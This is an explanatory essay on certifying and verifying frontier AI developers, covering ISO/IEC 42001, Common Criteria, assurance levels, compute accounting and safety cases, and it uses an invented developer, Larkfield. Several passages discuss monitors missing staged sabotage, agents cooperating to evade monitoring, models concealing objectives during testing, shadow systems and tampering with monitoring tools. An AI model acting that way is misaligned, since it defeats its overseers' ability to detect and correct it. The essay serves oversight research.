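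A company's certificate also shows very little about how other developers trained the models it uses. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* (2026) reports that an independent auditor recertified Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, in 2026 with no nonconformities. Microsoft is also certified for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, through which it offers models to business customers. Copilot runs by default on OpenAI's GPT-5 and offers Anthropic's Claude as an alternative. Microsoft reviews outside model providers for security and privacy before it adds their models. An auditor who confirms that Microsoft carries out those reviews learns something about Microsoft, but very little about how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

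IBM's certificate is narrower still. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, describe it as covering the management system for one family of language models, Granite.

### What the certificate leaves untested

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015) sets the general rules for certifying management systems. Under these rules, certification demonstrates that a system meets the specified requirements, that the organisation has put it into effect, and that it can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives". The company states the policy and objectives itself, which considerably limits what certification shows.

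Certifiers can be more cautious than the rules about what certification shows. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2026) confirms that Google Cloud's quality management system complies with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. It covers only software development, deployment and customer support for enterprise customers. In small print, the certifier adds that it examined only samples, so the certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that certification demonstrates a capacity to achieve objectives. Outsiders would be wise to rely on the certifier's narrower reading, since the certifier did the work.

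Suppose Larkfield obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for "the Larkfield API and business assistant". Larkfield has publicly claimed that it monitors every agent used inside the company and stops a release if a named test fails. The internal agents are outside the certificate's scope, so the certificate has no bearing on the monitoring claim.

Even if Larkfield widened the scope to include them, many questions about safety would remain. Its managers might learn that the monitoring system misses a third of the sabotage attempts that testers stage, decide that this risk is acceptable, and record the decision. An auditor would check that Larkfield had identified the risk, chosen a control and obtained the right approval, but the standard sets no maximum miss rate. Its definition of a control includes the caveat that controls may not always have the intended effect.

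The certificate also provides no information about any particular model's abilities. CEPA points out that certification does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude or that ChatGPT will answer accurately. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services. Larkfield could describe its management system as certified, but not its model.

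Some of these gaps come from applying a general standard to an unusual industry. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares international risk-management standards with the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish. The standards have a mature structure and have been used for decades, but they are often abstract, were not written for frontier AI, and change too slowly to keep up with it. The developers' frameworks contain concrete thresholds and tests, but often leave out how the company defines risk or why it chose those thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two. Under this approach, Larkfield's auditor would check that the company runs its release test and ask it to justify its choice of test and pass mark.

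### Common Criteria and the vendor's own claim

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an older information security scheme, comes closer to certifying a claim. It grew out of separate North American and European schemes in the 1990s. Governments use it when they buy products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards.

The vendor first writes a "security target", which identifies the product and version, the threats it is supposed to resist, the conditions in which it will be used, and the security functions the vendor claims. A licensed laboratory then examines the product against the target, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. More than thirty countries participate in an arrangement for recognising one another's certificates, although in most cases it covers only the lower levels of scrutiny.

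These seven levels are called evaluation assurance levels. At level 1, the laboratory mostly tests whether the product's functions work as described. At level 4, it also studies the detailed design, examines source code, checks how the vendor controls its development environment and looks for vulnerabilities. Level 7 requires the vendor to verify the design formally, using mathematical proof. The levels indicate how deeply the laboratory examines the product, much as assurance levels do for AI audits.

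At higher levels, evaluators examine the vendor's claims more closely and test the product against more capable attackers. But a level 5 product with modest claims may be less secure than a level 2 product with ambitious ones. To make products easier to compare, governments and industry groups write "protection profiles", which set common requirements for a type of product so that vendors cannot each choose their own.

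Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002. Its target followed a protection profile for environments with cooperative, well-managed users, where the threats were inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro objected at the time that this had little to do with how people used Windows, which was on the open internet. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Deliberate attackers on the internet were outside the certificate's assumptions, so the worm did not show it to be false, but many buyers would have learned of this exclusion only by reading the target.

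A security target for Larkfield's monitoring system might include the assumption that agents do not cooperate to evade monitoring. If so, that assumption would matter more than the assurance level, and a certifier should print it on the front of the certificate.

Common Criteria certificates also apply to a specific version and configuration, so they may not cover a product after an update. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the UK government unit RTAU, notes that more detailed cybersecurity certificates tend to go out of date sooner. One response is to assess the whole system rather than concentrate on individual measurements. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, which is a practical reason to certify the procedures that carry over from one model to the next.

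### A worked example

How much a process certificate should change an outsider's mind depends on how reliable the certifier is and how closely the process is connected to the claim. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose 1,000 developers make the same safety claim, and 600 of them follow a certain process. The claim is true for 90% of those 600 and 60% of the other 400. All 1,000 apply to one certifier, which passes 95% of the developers that follow the process and mistakenly passes 30% of those that do not.

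| | Follow the process | Do not follow it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Claim is true | 540 | 240 | 780 |
| Certified | 570 | 120 | 690 |
| Certified and claim is true | 513 | 72 | 585 |

Before looking at any certificates, an outsider should be 78% confident in a developer's claim, because it is true for 780 of the 1,000.

The certifier passes 570 developers that follow the process (95% of 600) and 120 that do not (30% of 400), so about 83% of the 690 certified developers follow the process. The safety claim is true for 513 of the first group (90% of 570) and 72 of the second (60% of 120). It is therefore true for 585 of the 690 certified developers, or about 85%.

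The certificate therefore raises confidence from 78% to about 85%. That increase may be useful, but the claim is still false for roughly one certified developer in seven.

A perfect certifier would pass all 600 developers that follow the process and no others. The safety claim is true for 540 of them, so certifying the process can raise confidence in the claim to 90% at most. The remaining 10% meet all the certifier's requirements, but their claims are still false.

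The calculation assumes that once an outsider knows whether a developer follows the process, the certificate adds no further information about the claim. Under that assumption, the general rule is:

confidence in the claim = 60% + 30% × (probability that the developer follows the process)

Better auditing can improve only the probability in brackets. The 30% is the difference the process makes to the probability that the claim is true, and it depends on which process is chosen. If the claim were equally likely to be true with or without the process, that figure would be zero, and even a perfect certificate would provide no evidence for the claim.

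Choosing a better process can raise confidence more than improving the auditing. Suppose the original certifier, still making the same mistakes, certified a different process, and the claim was true for 98% of the developers that followed it. Confidence after certification would be about 91%, slightly higher than with the perfect certifier and the weaker process.

The ceiling also depends on the kind of claim. Larkfield's claim that it monitors every agent is nearly identical to a description of its process, so a thorough audit could bring an outsider close to certainty. If Larkfield claimed that no agent could do serious damage unnoticed, the ceiling would depend on how well the monitoring works, which auditors can't establish just by checking that it takes place.

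### Evidence on the link between process and outcome

Nobody has measured these percentages for frontier developers. Researchers have studied the effects of older management-system standards, mostly by comparing certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones.

Selection is a large obstacle to telling whether certification improves safety. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. If so, certified companies would do better even if certification changed nothing. A customer who only wants to pick a safe supplier can ignore this problem, because the certificate is informative either way, but it matters a great deal to a certifier that hopes to make developers safer.

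*Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records with US government injury data to study OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses. After certification, their cases fell by about 20% relative to comparable workplaces. This is probably the most encouraging result for process certification because the study measured safety itself, though about four-fifths of the expected cases still occurred.

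The results for ISO 9001 are weaker, as one might expect of a quality standard. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, examined nearly 1,000 companies in California and matched those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates declined slightly, but total injury costs did not. A certificate may thus be good evidence that a company is well managed but poor evidence about a harm the standard does not address.

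ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is a closer parallel to a non-binding certifier. It does not limit emissions, and Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, describe its monitoring and sanctions as weak. They studied more than 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for past emissions, past compliance and the facilities' decision to join.

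But facilities with the same certificate can behave quite differently. Aravind and Christmann's *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011) found that some certified facilities implemented ISO 14001 much more thoroughly than others, and that the thorough ones had better environmental performance. In the worked example, developers like the less thorough facilities would be among the 120 that the certifier passes by mistake.

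Together, these studies suggest a real but moderate link, though it is hard to say how far they apply to frontier AI. Injuries and emissions are frequent, fairly easy to count and often reported to a government, so researchers could measure the effect of certification, and managers get regular feedback on whether their procedures work. A developer trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened gets much less feedback.

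### Two failures under certification

Averages from large studies can hide what happens when a company sets out to deceive its auditors. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer, under EU medical device rules. PIP needed that approval to sell its products. For years it filled many of its implants with cheaper, unauthorised industrial silicone.

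According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the implant manufacturer PIP between November 1998 and November 2008, all of them announced. It did not inspect PIP's business records or order an examination of the implants. PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived, but the purchasing records might have revealed that the company was buying too little of the approved gel. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

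The court held that the certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records, but had to act if evidence suggested that a device did not comply. TÜV Rheinland could therefore have followed the required audit procedure and still missed the fraud. The EU now requires an unannounced audit of such manufacturers at least once every five years.

Ali Enterprises was a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA certified it under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. On 11 September that year, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many of them. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of arson, but they were not responsible for the lack of escape routes, which the certificate was supposed to cover.

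RINA had relied on a local firm to carry out the audit. ISO/IEC 42006 now prohibits bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 from outsourcing audits in this way.

In both cases the certified process was probably sound. Implants with approved silicone would have been safer, and open exits would have saved lives. The certificates failed because the companies weren't doing what they were certified as doing. The worked example represents this failure as the certifier's 30% error rate, which may be far higher for a company that intends to deceive. PIP is the more worrying precedent for AI. An auditor could have noticed a locked door by walking through the factory, but Larkfield would control the computers that hold its logs. If it knew which week's logs the auditor would request, it could prepare them.

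### When there is little else to certify

Despite these weaknesses, the case for process certification is much stronger when failures are rare and catastrophic, because nobody can wait to count them. For ordinary failures, such as wrong answers in a customer-service product, a certifier could measure how often they happen and certify the outcome directly.

By a rule of thumb from statistics, if an event has not happened in a number of independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about three divided by that number. To show from experience alone that a release has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer would therefore need about 3,000 releases without one. At ten releases a year, that would take 300 years. Even then, the early releases would be poor evidence about the later ones because the models would have changed so much.

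Aviation regulators have faced a version of this problem for decades. They want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single test system would have to run for more than 100,000 years to reach that total. Makers of flight software therefore follow a standard called DO-178C, which sets out how to plan, write, review and test the code, and is stricter where a failure would be worse. Regulators accept evidence that the maker followed the process because they have no practical way to measure the failure rate in advance.

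The comparison with aviation has limits. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that neither testing nor evidence of good development practice could justify confidence in failure rates that low. Aviation has since accumulated a long operating record, and investigators publish what they learn from accidents, so regulators can see whether their procedures are roughly adequate. Frontier AI has a short record, and its systems change faster. A certifier could be sure that Larkfield follows its procedures but have only a rough idea of how much they reduce the risk of catastrophe.

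Process certification is still useful because some procedures are plainly necessary, even if nobody knows whether they are sufficient. If a company has no written rule for stopping a release, or ignores its monitoring alerts, outsiders have a reason to disbelieve its safety claims, and a certifier can discover this before any harm occurs. In the worked example, refusing a certificate is also more informative than granting one. Of the 310 developers that fail, only 195 have true claims, so confidence in a failing developer's claims falls from 78% to about 63%.

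The other reason is that some steps towards a catastrophe are common enough to measure. Nobody can observe how often Larkfield's agents will cause a disaster, but testers can stage 200 sabotage attempts and count how many the monitoring system catches. If the certifier's criteria include a minimum catch rate, the certificate covers a procedure that has been shown to catch staged sabotage, so following it is stronger evidence of safety. How much stronger depends on how closely the staged attempts resemble real sabotage, which is hard to establish when models may recognise a test.

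## How does certification differ from verification?

When TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the implant maker PIP, they relied largely on what the company chose to show them. Verification, by contrast, covers methods that should work even when a company wants to mislead. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. For frontier AI, this means confirming claims about how a company develops and uses its systems without exposing its secrets or weakening its security.

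The brief lists five kinds of facts that outsiders could verify:

- how much computing capacity exists, measured by the number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption or their power
- whether AI systems follow declared protocols
- what data and training practices a developer uses
- where AI systems are running
- whether a particular industry, such as healthcare or the military, is using a system

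The Board thinks outsiders could confirm, now or soon, how a developer divides its computing power between training models and running them, roughly where its chips are, where its training data came from, and whether it carried out the safety tests it promised. What happens inside a model is much harder to confirm, even for the company that built it. Larkfield, the invented developer, claims that it monitors every agent. This is a claim about a protocol, so it is easier to confirm, at least in theory.

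Authors use the word "verification" in different ways. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, an attestation is the statement that follows an assessment, so under the Board's definition an ordinary certificate might count as verification. Brundage and colleagues treat verifying a company's claims as part of every frontier AI audit, including a shallow one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers rules rather than claims, describing mechanisms that give one party more confidence that another is following an agreement, usually by detecting violations. Verification contrasts most clearly with certification in the narrow sense of establishing that a particular claim is true from evidence the claimant cannot easily falsify.

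### Five differences

A certifier checks whether an organisation meets criteria fixed in advance, while a verifier checks whether a particular statement is true. Larkfield could be correctly certified for meeting every monitoring criterion even if it had one unmonitored agent, which would make the statement "every agent is monitored" false.

Certification and verification also rely on different evidence. A certifier's auditors read records and interview staff, and the company produces most of what they see. Verifiers look for evidence outside the company's control. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. A model's weights (the numbers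 it learns in training) give off no such signal about how it will behave. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but computations in a data centre leave no physical traces that would distinguish permitted ones from prohibited ones. Verifiers of AI therefore have to arrange for the evidence to exist, for example by having the company keep logs that reveal any tampering.

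Certifiers generally assume that the records they sample are representative and that the client is not staging them, whereas people who design verification assume that the other side may cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for methods that would work against a state determined to hide what it is doing.

Certificates and verified facts also remain valid for different lengths of time. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts about three years, with yearly checks. A verified fact about the past never expires. If Larkfield monitored every agent on 3 March, that will always be true. But that doesn't show what happened on 4 March, so verifying an ongoing claim requires continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose bringing some of this monitoring into certification through "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions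 it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and the certifier would flag or downgrade it when one of them changes materially. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

Finally, a negative finding has different consequences. A company that fails a certification audit can usually correct the problem and try again, and if it refuses access, no audit takes place. Under an arms-control agreement, a negative finding is evidence of a breach. Baker and colleagues note that the other parties may also treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a breach, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A body without binding powers could adopt the same presumption. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar rule, that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors already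 do.

Verification does not remove all doubt. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it would accept and how much spying it feared inspectors might do, rather than on seismology. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. A certifier of AI developers would face a smaller version of the same choice, because each extra week of logs it read would give it more assurance but also expose more of the company's secrets.

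### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that an auditor can tell readers how much doubt remains. Like the Common Criteria levels, they show how thorough the assessment was, but they apply to companies as well as products.

At AAL-1, "limited assurance", auditors examine one AI system. They query several versions of it through the developer's programming interface, switch its safety filters on and off, read its chains of thought and see a few internal documents. Otherwise, they rely largely on what the company tells them. Auditors at this level can discover that a model writes working code for cyberattacks, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its policies. They cannot detect an undisclosed system or any deliberate concealment.

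At AAL-2, "moderate assurance", auditors also look at how the company works. They interview staff in several departments, read unredacted internal safety arguments, and see samples of training logs and records of the company's computing use. They rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. For example, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they are auditing is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness or the selective publication of favourable results. The auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a company that runs a hidden "shadow" system could pass.

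AAL-3, "high assurance", puts everything the company does in scope. Auditors have full access to the models' internals, can examine any system or decision, and see internal communications about safety as they happen. They should be able to detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. They would still miss extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools themselves.

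AAL-4, "very high assurance", is for readers who expect the company to cheat at every opportunity. Several independently chosen teams make short-notice inspections, take apart sample chips to check for tampering, and use hardware that produces signed records of what it has run. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting computing power that the company has not accounted for. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and think it would probably need government involvement. AAL-4 could still fail against a completely new method of evasion.

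The important difference between certification and verification is whether the audit accounts for possible deception by the developer. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can be much more thorough than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but they also assume the developer is acting in good faith. Verification in the narrow sense begins at AAL-3.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
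|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible; early pilots complete |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Perhaps several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Perhaps several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the last two dates were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

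Since then, demand for auditors has grown. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, according to the White House, companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. An external auditor could get three weeks with a programming interface or six months with internal records, so the agreement to hire one does not determine the assurance level. AAL-2 needs no new hardware, so it now depends mostly on how much access developers will grant.

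The dates for the higher levels look optimistic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature. They include cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, which Brundage and colleagues cite as an example of evidence available at AAL-3. Ansari expects such mechanisms to need 18 months to four years of research, then another four years to spread widely enough. A single company might reach AAL-3 sooner by relying on people instead. Brundage and colleagues suggest carefully vetted auditors working inside the company with at least an employee's access, although this would be hard to extend to a whole industry.

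### What verifying an international agreement would take

Most research on verification concerns agreements between states, especially the United States and China. Baker and colleagues say verifiers have to confirm both that each side's declared computing follows the rules and that neither side is doing any large-scale computing it has not declared.

Verification starts with finding the chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. A less intrusive method would estimate each chip's location from the delays in signals it exchanges with servers around the world. Each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

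Verifiers then use compute accounting to establish what the chips are doing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares what it used them for, and verifiers check the declaration, partly by rerunning a sample of the jobs and comparing the results. If they can account for 7 million chip-hours and the smallest prohibited training run takes 1 million, the remaining 200,000 are too few for the data centre to have carried one out on its own.

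But five data centres with the same remainder could together produce the missing million. Scher and Thiergart expect splitting a training run across many sites to become practical, which would force verifiers to monitor much smaller sites. A site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could hide such a site. Rerunning jobs also requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which they would first have to build.

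A developer may also submit a different model for testing from the one it uses. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, can help. It runs only code both sides have approved, and hides the model from the testers and the test questions from the developer. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon, but warned that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

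Verification methods that rely on people are the most developed. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The other three layers use features built into chips or devices attached to chips, and states could probably evade these layers until much more research is done.

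Finding hidden chips may remain difficult even then. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements. They concluded that as dangerous AI came to need less computing power, finding hidden sites would be the first task to fail, while monitoring known ones would remain workable. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But its separate search for large data centres located sites holding only 15% of the total.

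Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research, though inspectors with enough access could often substitute for missing technology. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed widely about whether hardware that rival states could rely on could be built. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

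The tools were still missing in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary. A few weeks later, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommended that the United States speed up the development of verification technology.

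A certifier that companies invite in has an easier task, because it only has to account for those companies' computing and doesn't have to search the world for secret data centres. Ansari also argues that hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. That standard would suit a body whose only sanction is to publish what it finds.

### Safety cases

Verification can also apply to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular use. Scher and Thiergart describe four kinds of argument a developer might make: that the system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it would behave well even if it had the opportunity to do harm, or that AI advisers already shown to be trustworthy have judged it safe.

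In one proposed scheme, an international body would approve or reject each safety case before the developer trained or released the system, and verifiers would then check that the developer kept to it. They could rerun parts of the training to confirm that it matched the plan, and use a trusted execution environment to confirm the test results. If the case relied on filters or monitors, verifiers would have to confirm that these were running on every copy of the model. The simplest way is to keep the weights in a few secure places and check the controls there.

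A developer might depart from an approved case for ordinary commercial reasons. For example, if the case covered only the use of a model for AI research, the company could not use it to run a pharmaceutical business, however profitable that would be.

Scher and Thiergart think this kind of checking would probably work if the technology existed, but they add that somebody still has to make the safety cases good. Suppose Larkfield's case depends on its monitor catching 95% of staged sabotage attempts. Verifiers could confirm that Larkfield ran the tests, that the result was 95%, and that the monitor covers every copy of the model. But the case would still be poor if the staged attempts were much cruder than anything a capable model would try. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that proving a company followed a rule does not prove that the rule deals with the danger.

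Neither verification nor a process certificate can make up for badly chosen criteria. Someone with expertise still has to judge whether a company's safety argument is sound. There may be nobody at the company who fully understands the argument, particularly if AI systems did much of the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that none of the earlier audit proposals, including the AALs, would examine how well the people involved understand their work.

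### Checking Larkfield's monitoring claim

A certifier could use Larkfield's register of agents and a sample of their logs to establish that the company normally follows its monitoring procedure, but this method would not cover any agents missing from the register.

A verifier could instead measure how much computing Larkfield's chips do and subtract everything the monitored agents and other declared work explain. Anything left over might be an unmonitored agent. But if Larkfield has 50,000 chips and the accounting is accurate to within 1%, up to 500 chips could be doing something unexplained, which is enough to run a great many agents. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips working for months. Those methods could probably rule out a large secret training run at Larkfield, but they are poorly suited to finding a single agent that an engineer started. The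 agent might also run on another company's model and use none of Larkfield's chips.

Small actions, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out on a USB stick, can have large consequences and leave almost no trace. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. They suggest combining compute accounting with rewards for whistleblowers. When one person acts alone, a report from a colleague who noticed may well be the best available evidence.

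Larkfield could make its claim easier to verify by running its models only in a few secure places and requiring every request to pass through one monitored gateway. Then nobody would need to find every agent. The certifier could check that the company maintained the gateway, and a verifier could look for ways around it. This would cover Larkfield's own models, but outside models would still need a rule.

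Neither method would show whether the monitor recognises sabotage when it sees it. For that, somebody has to test the monitor.

### Is a certificate without verification false comfort?

Some critics think certifying what is easy to check does harm, because it leads people to believe things nobody has established. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. A fragile claim may be true, but people trust it more than they should. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. Good test results cannot establish this, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one.

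A review of 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments found that the evidence they accept often depends on more access than independent verifiers have. A company may therefore satisfy the law with documents and its own statements even though nobody outside the company can check the underlying claim.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* makes a similar complaint about the September 2026 accord between the White House and AI companies. Its author worked for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, which by law can accept only agreements that are effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord instead records that the companies "believe" each of them "should" have layers of controls and audits, a promise that nobody could show a company had broken.

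Financial auditors call this problem the expectations gap. The public tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors do not promise that much.

A certifier can avoid claiming more than its assessors have shown by stating exactly how much they examined. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its assurance level, what the audit left out and why, including any refusal of access. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes limits on access in its ratings. The lowest of its four ratings means that the assessors had too little access to judge. If any stage of a system's development gets that rating, the whole system gets it too, so a developer cannot earn a good overall grade by withholding access to one stage.

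This answers the charge that the certifier misleads people, but it doesn't ensure that people understand the certificate correctly. The limits of Windows 2000's certificate were in writing, but many buyers would still have missed them. A certifier should therefore forbid companies to display its mark without the assurance level beside it, and withdraw the certificate if they do. It can enforce this rule by contract, without any legal powers over AI.

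The reply is weaker for claims that the evidence cannot support at the level in question. Tests that look inside a model may eventually help with hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors applied to a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Independent verifiers rarely have the access to run such tests, and deception may be so rare that even this error rate would be a problem. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, the detectors would flag 95 to 99 of them along with about 10,000 honest ones.

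The certifier should refuse to certify that a model has no hidden objectives, even on a certificate labelled "AAL-1". It could instead confirm that Larkfield tested for them, name the method and report the result.

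## What should a certifier's mandate cover?

A non-binding body needs developers to accept its mandate, but the terms must also withstand a disagreement with a company that is free to leave. If Larkfield, the invented developer, asked for a certificate that its models had no hidden objectives, the certifier could point to a clause that forbids issuing such a certificate.

### The object and the risks

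The simplest thing to certify is a single model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of frontier developers, gives outside assessment roughly this scope, describing it as a way to confirm evaluations or claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards "where appropriate".

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead people about its developer. Auditors might approve a developer's flagship product and never see an internal model with much broader permissions. Their test results may no longer apply once an engineer gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm when other software chains its actions together. And a company can protect its public service well but its model weights badly, so a thief could steal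 the model and run it without the safeguards.

A certifier could also choose a scope between the two and certify a model together with its permissions and safeguards. This is the narrowest scope that makes sense for Larkfield's monitoring claim, because an agent's risk depends on which accounts it can use and who is watching it. But it would be too narrow for the claim that a failed test stops a release, because that depends on who in the company has the authority to stop one. The certifier should therefore certify a named company procedure and list the models and permissions it examined.

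The mandate should cover developers' internal use of their models from the start. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts internal use as deployment. It points to evidence that models can reach dangerous capability thresholds inside a company before the public can use them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already accepted some scrutiny of internal use by taking part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from agents used inside the four companies.

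Brundage and colleagues propose covering four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and harms that emerge from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. They compared this list with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only incidents outside the four categories either did not involve frontier AI or had not caused very significant harm.

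ARI's list has five domains, which it drew up with developers' current testing abilities in mind:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

This leaves out emotional dependence and has no separate domain for theft of model weights. A new certifier probably can't cover either list properly, since each domain needs its own specialists. It would do better to start with one or two risks for which developers already have written procedures, and to name the others on the certificate as exclusions.

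### Checking a company against its own framework

The certifier needs criteria before it can audit, and the quickest source is the developer's safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an outsider could check whether a company follows its published framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

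The reviewer first has to make the framework's promises measurable. Grading each promise as written takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. Alternatively, the company can translate its promises into specific controls, and the reviewer tests a random sample. Larkfield's controls might include refusing an agent a login until it is on the register, checking the register each week against the jobs that are running, and requiring someone to read serious alerts within 24 hours. A third method grades the maturity of each process on a five-level scale, which Homewood and colleagues think probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

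The reviewer can draw on four kinds of evidence. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes internal reports and approval emails. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff or following a piece of work from start to finish. Technical evidence comes from system logs and tests of the models. Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three designs.

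| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Framework as written | Light set of controls | Comprehensive set of controls |
| Public disclosure | That a review took place | Overall result | Summary report |
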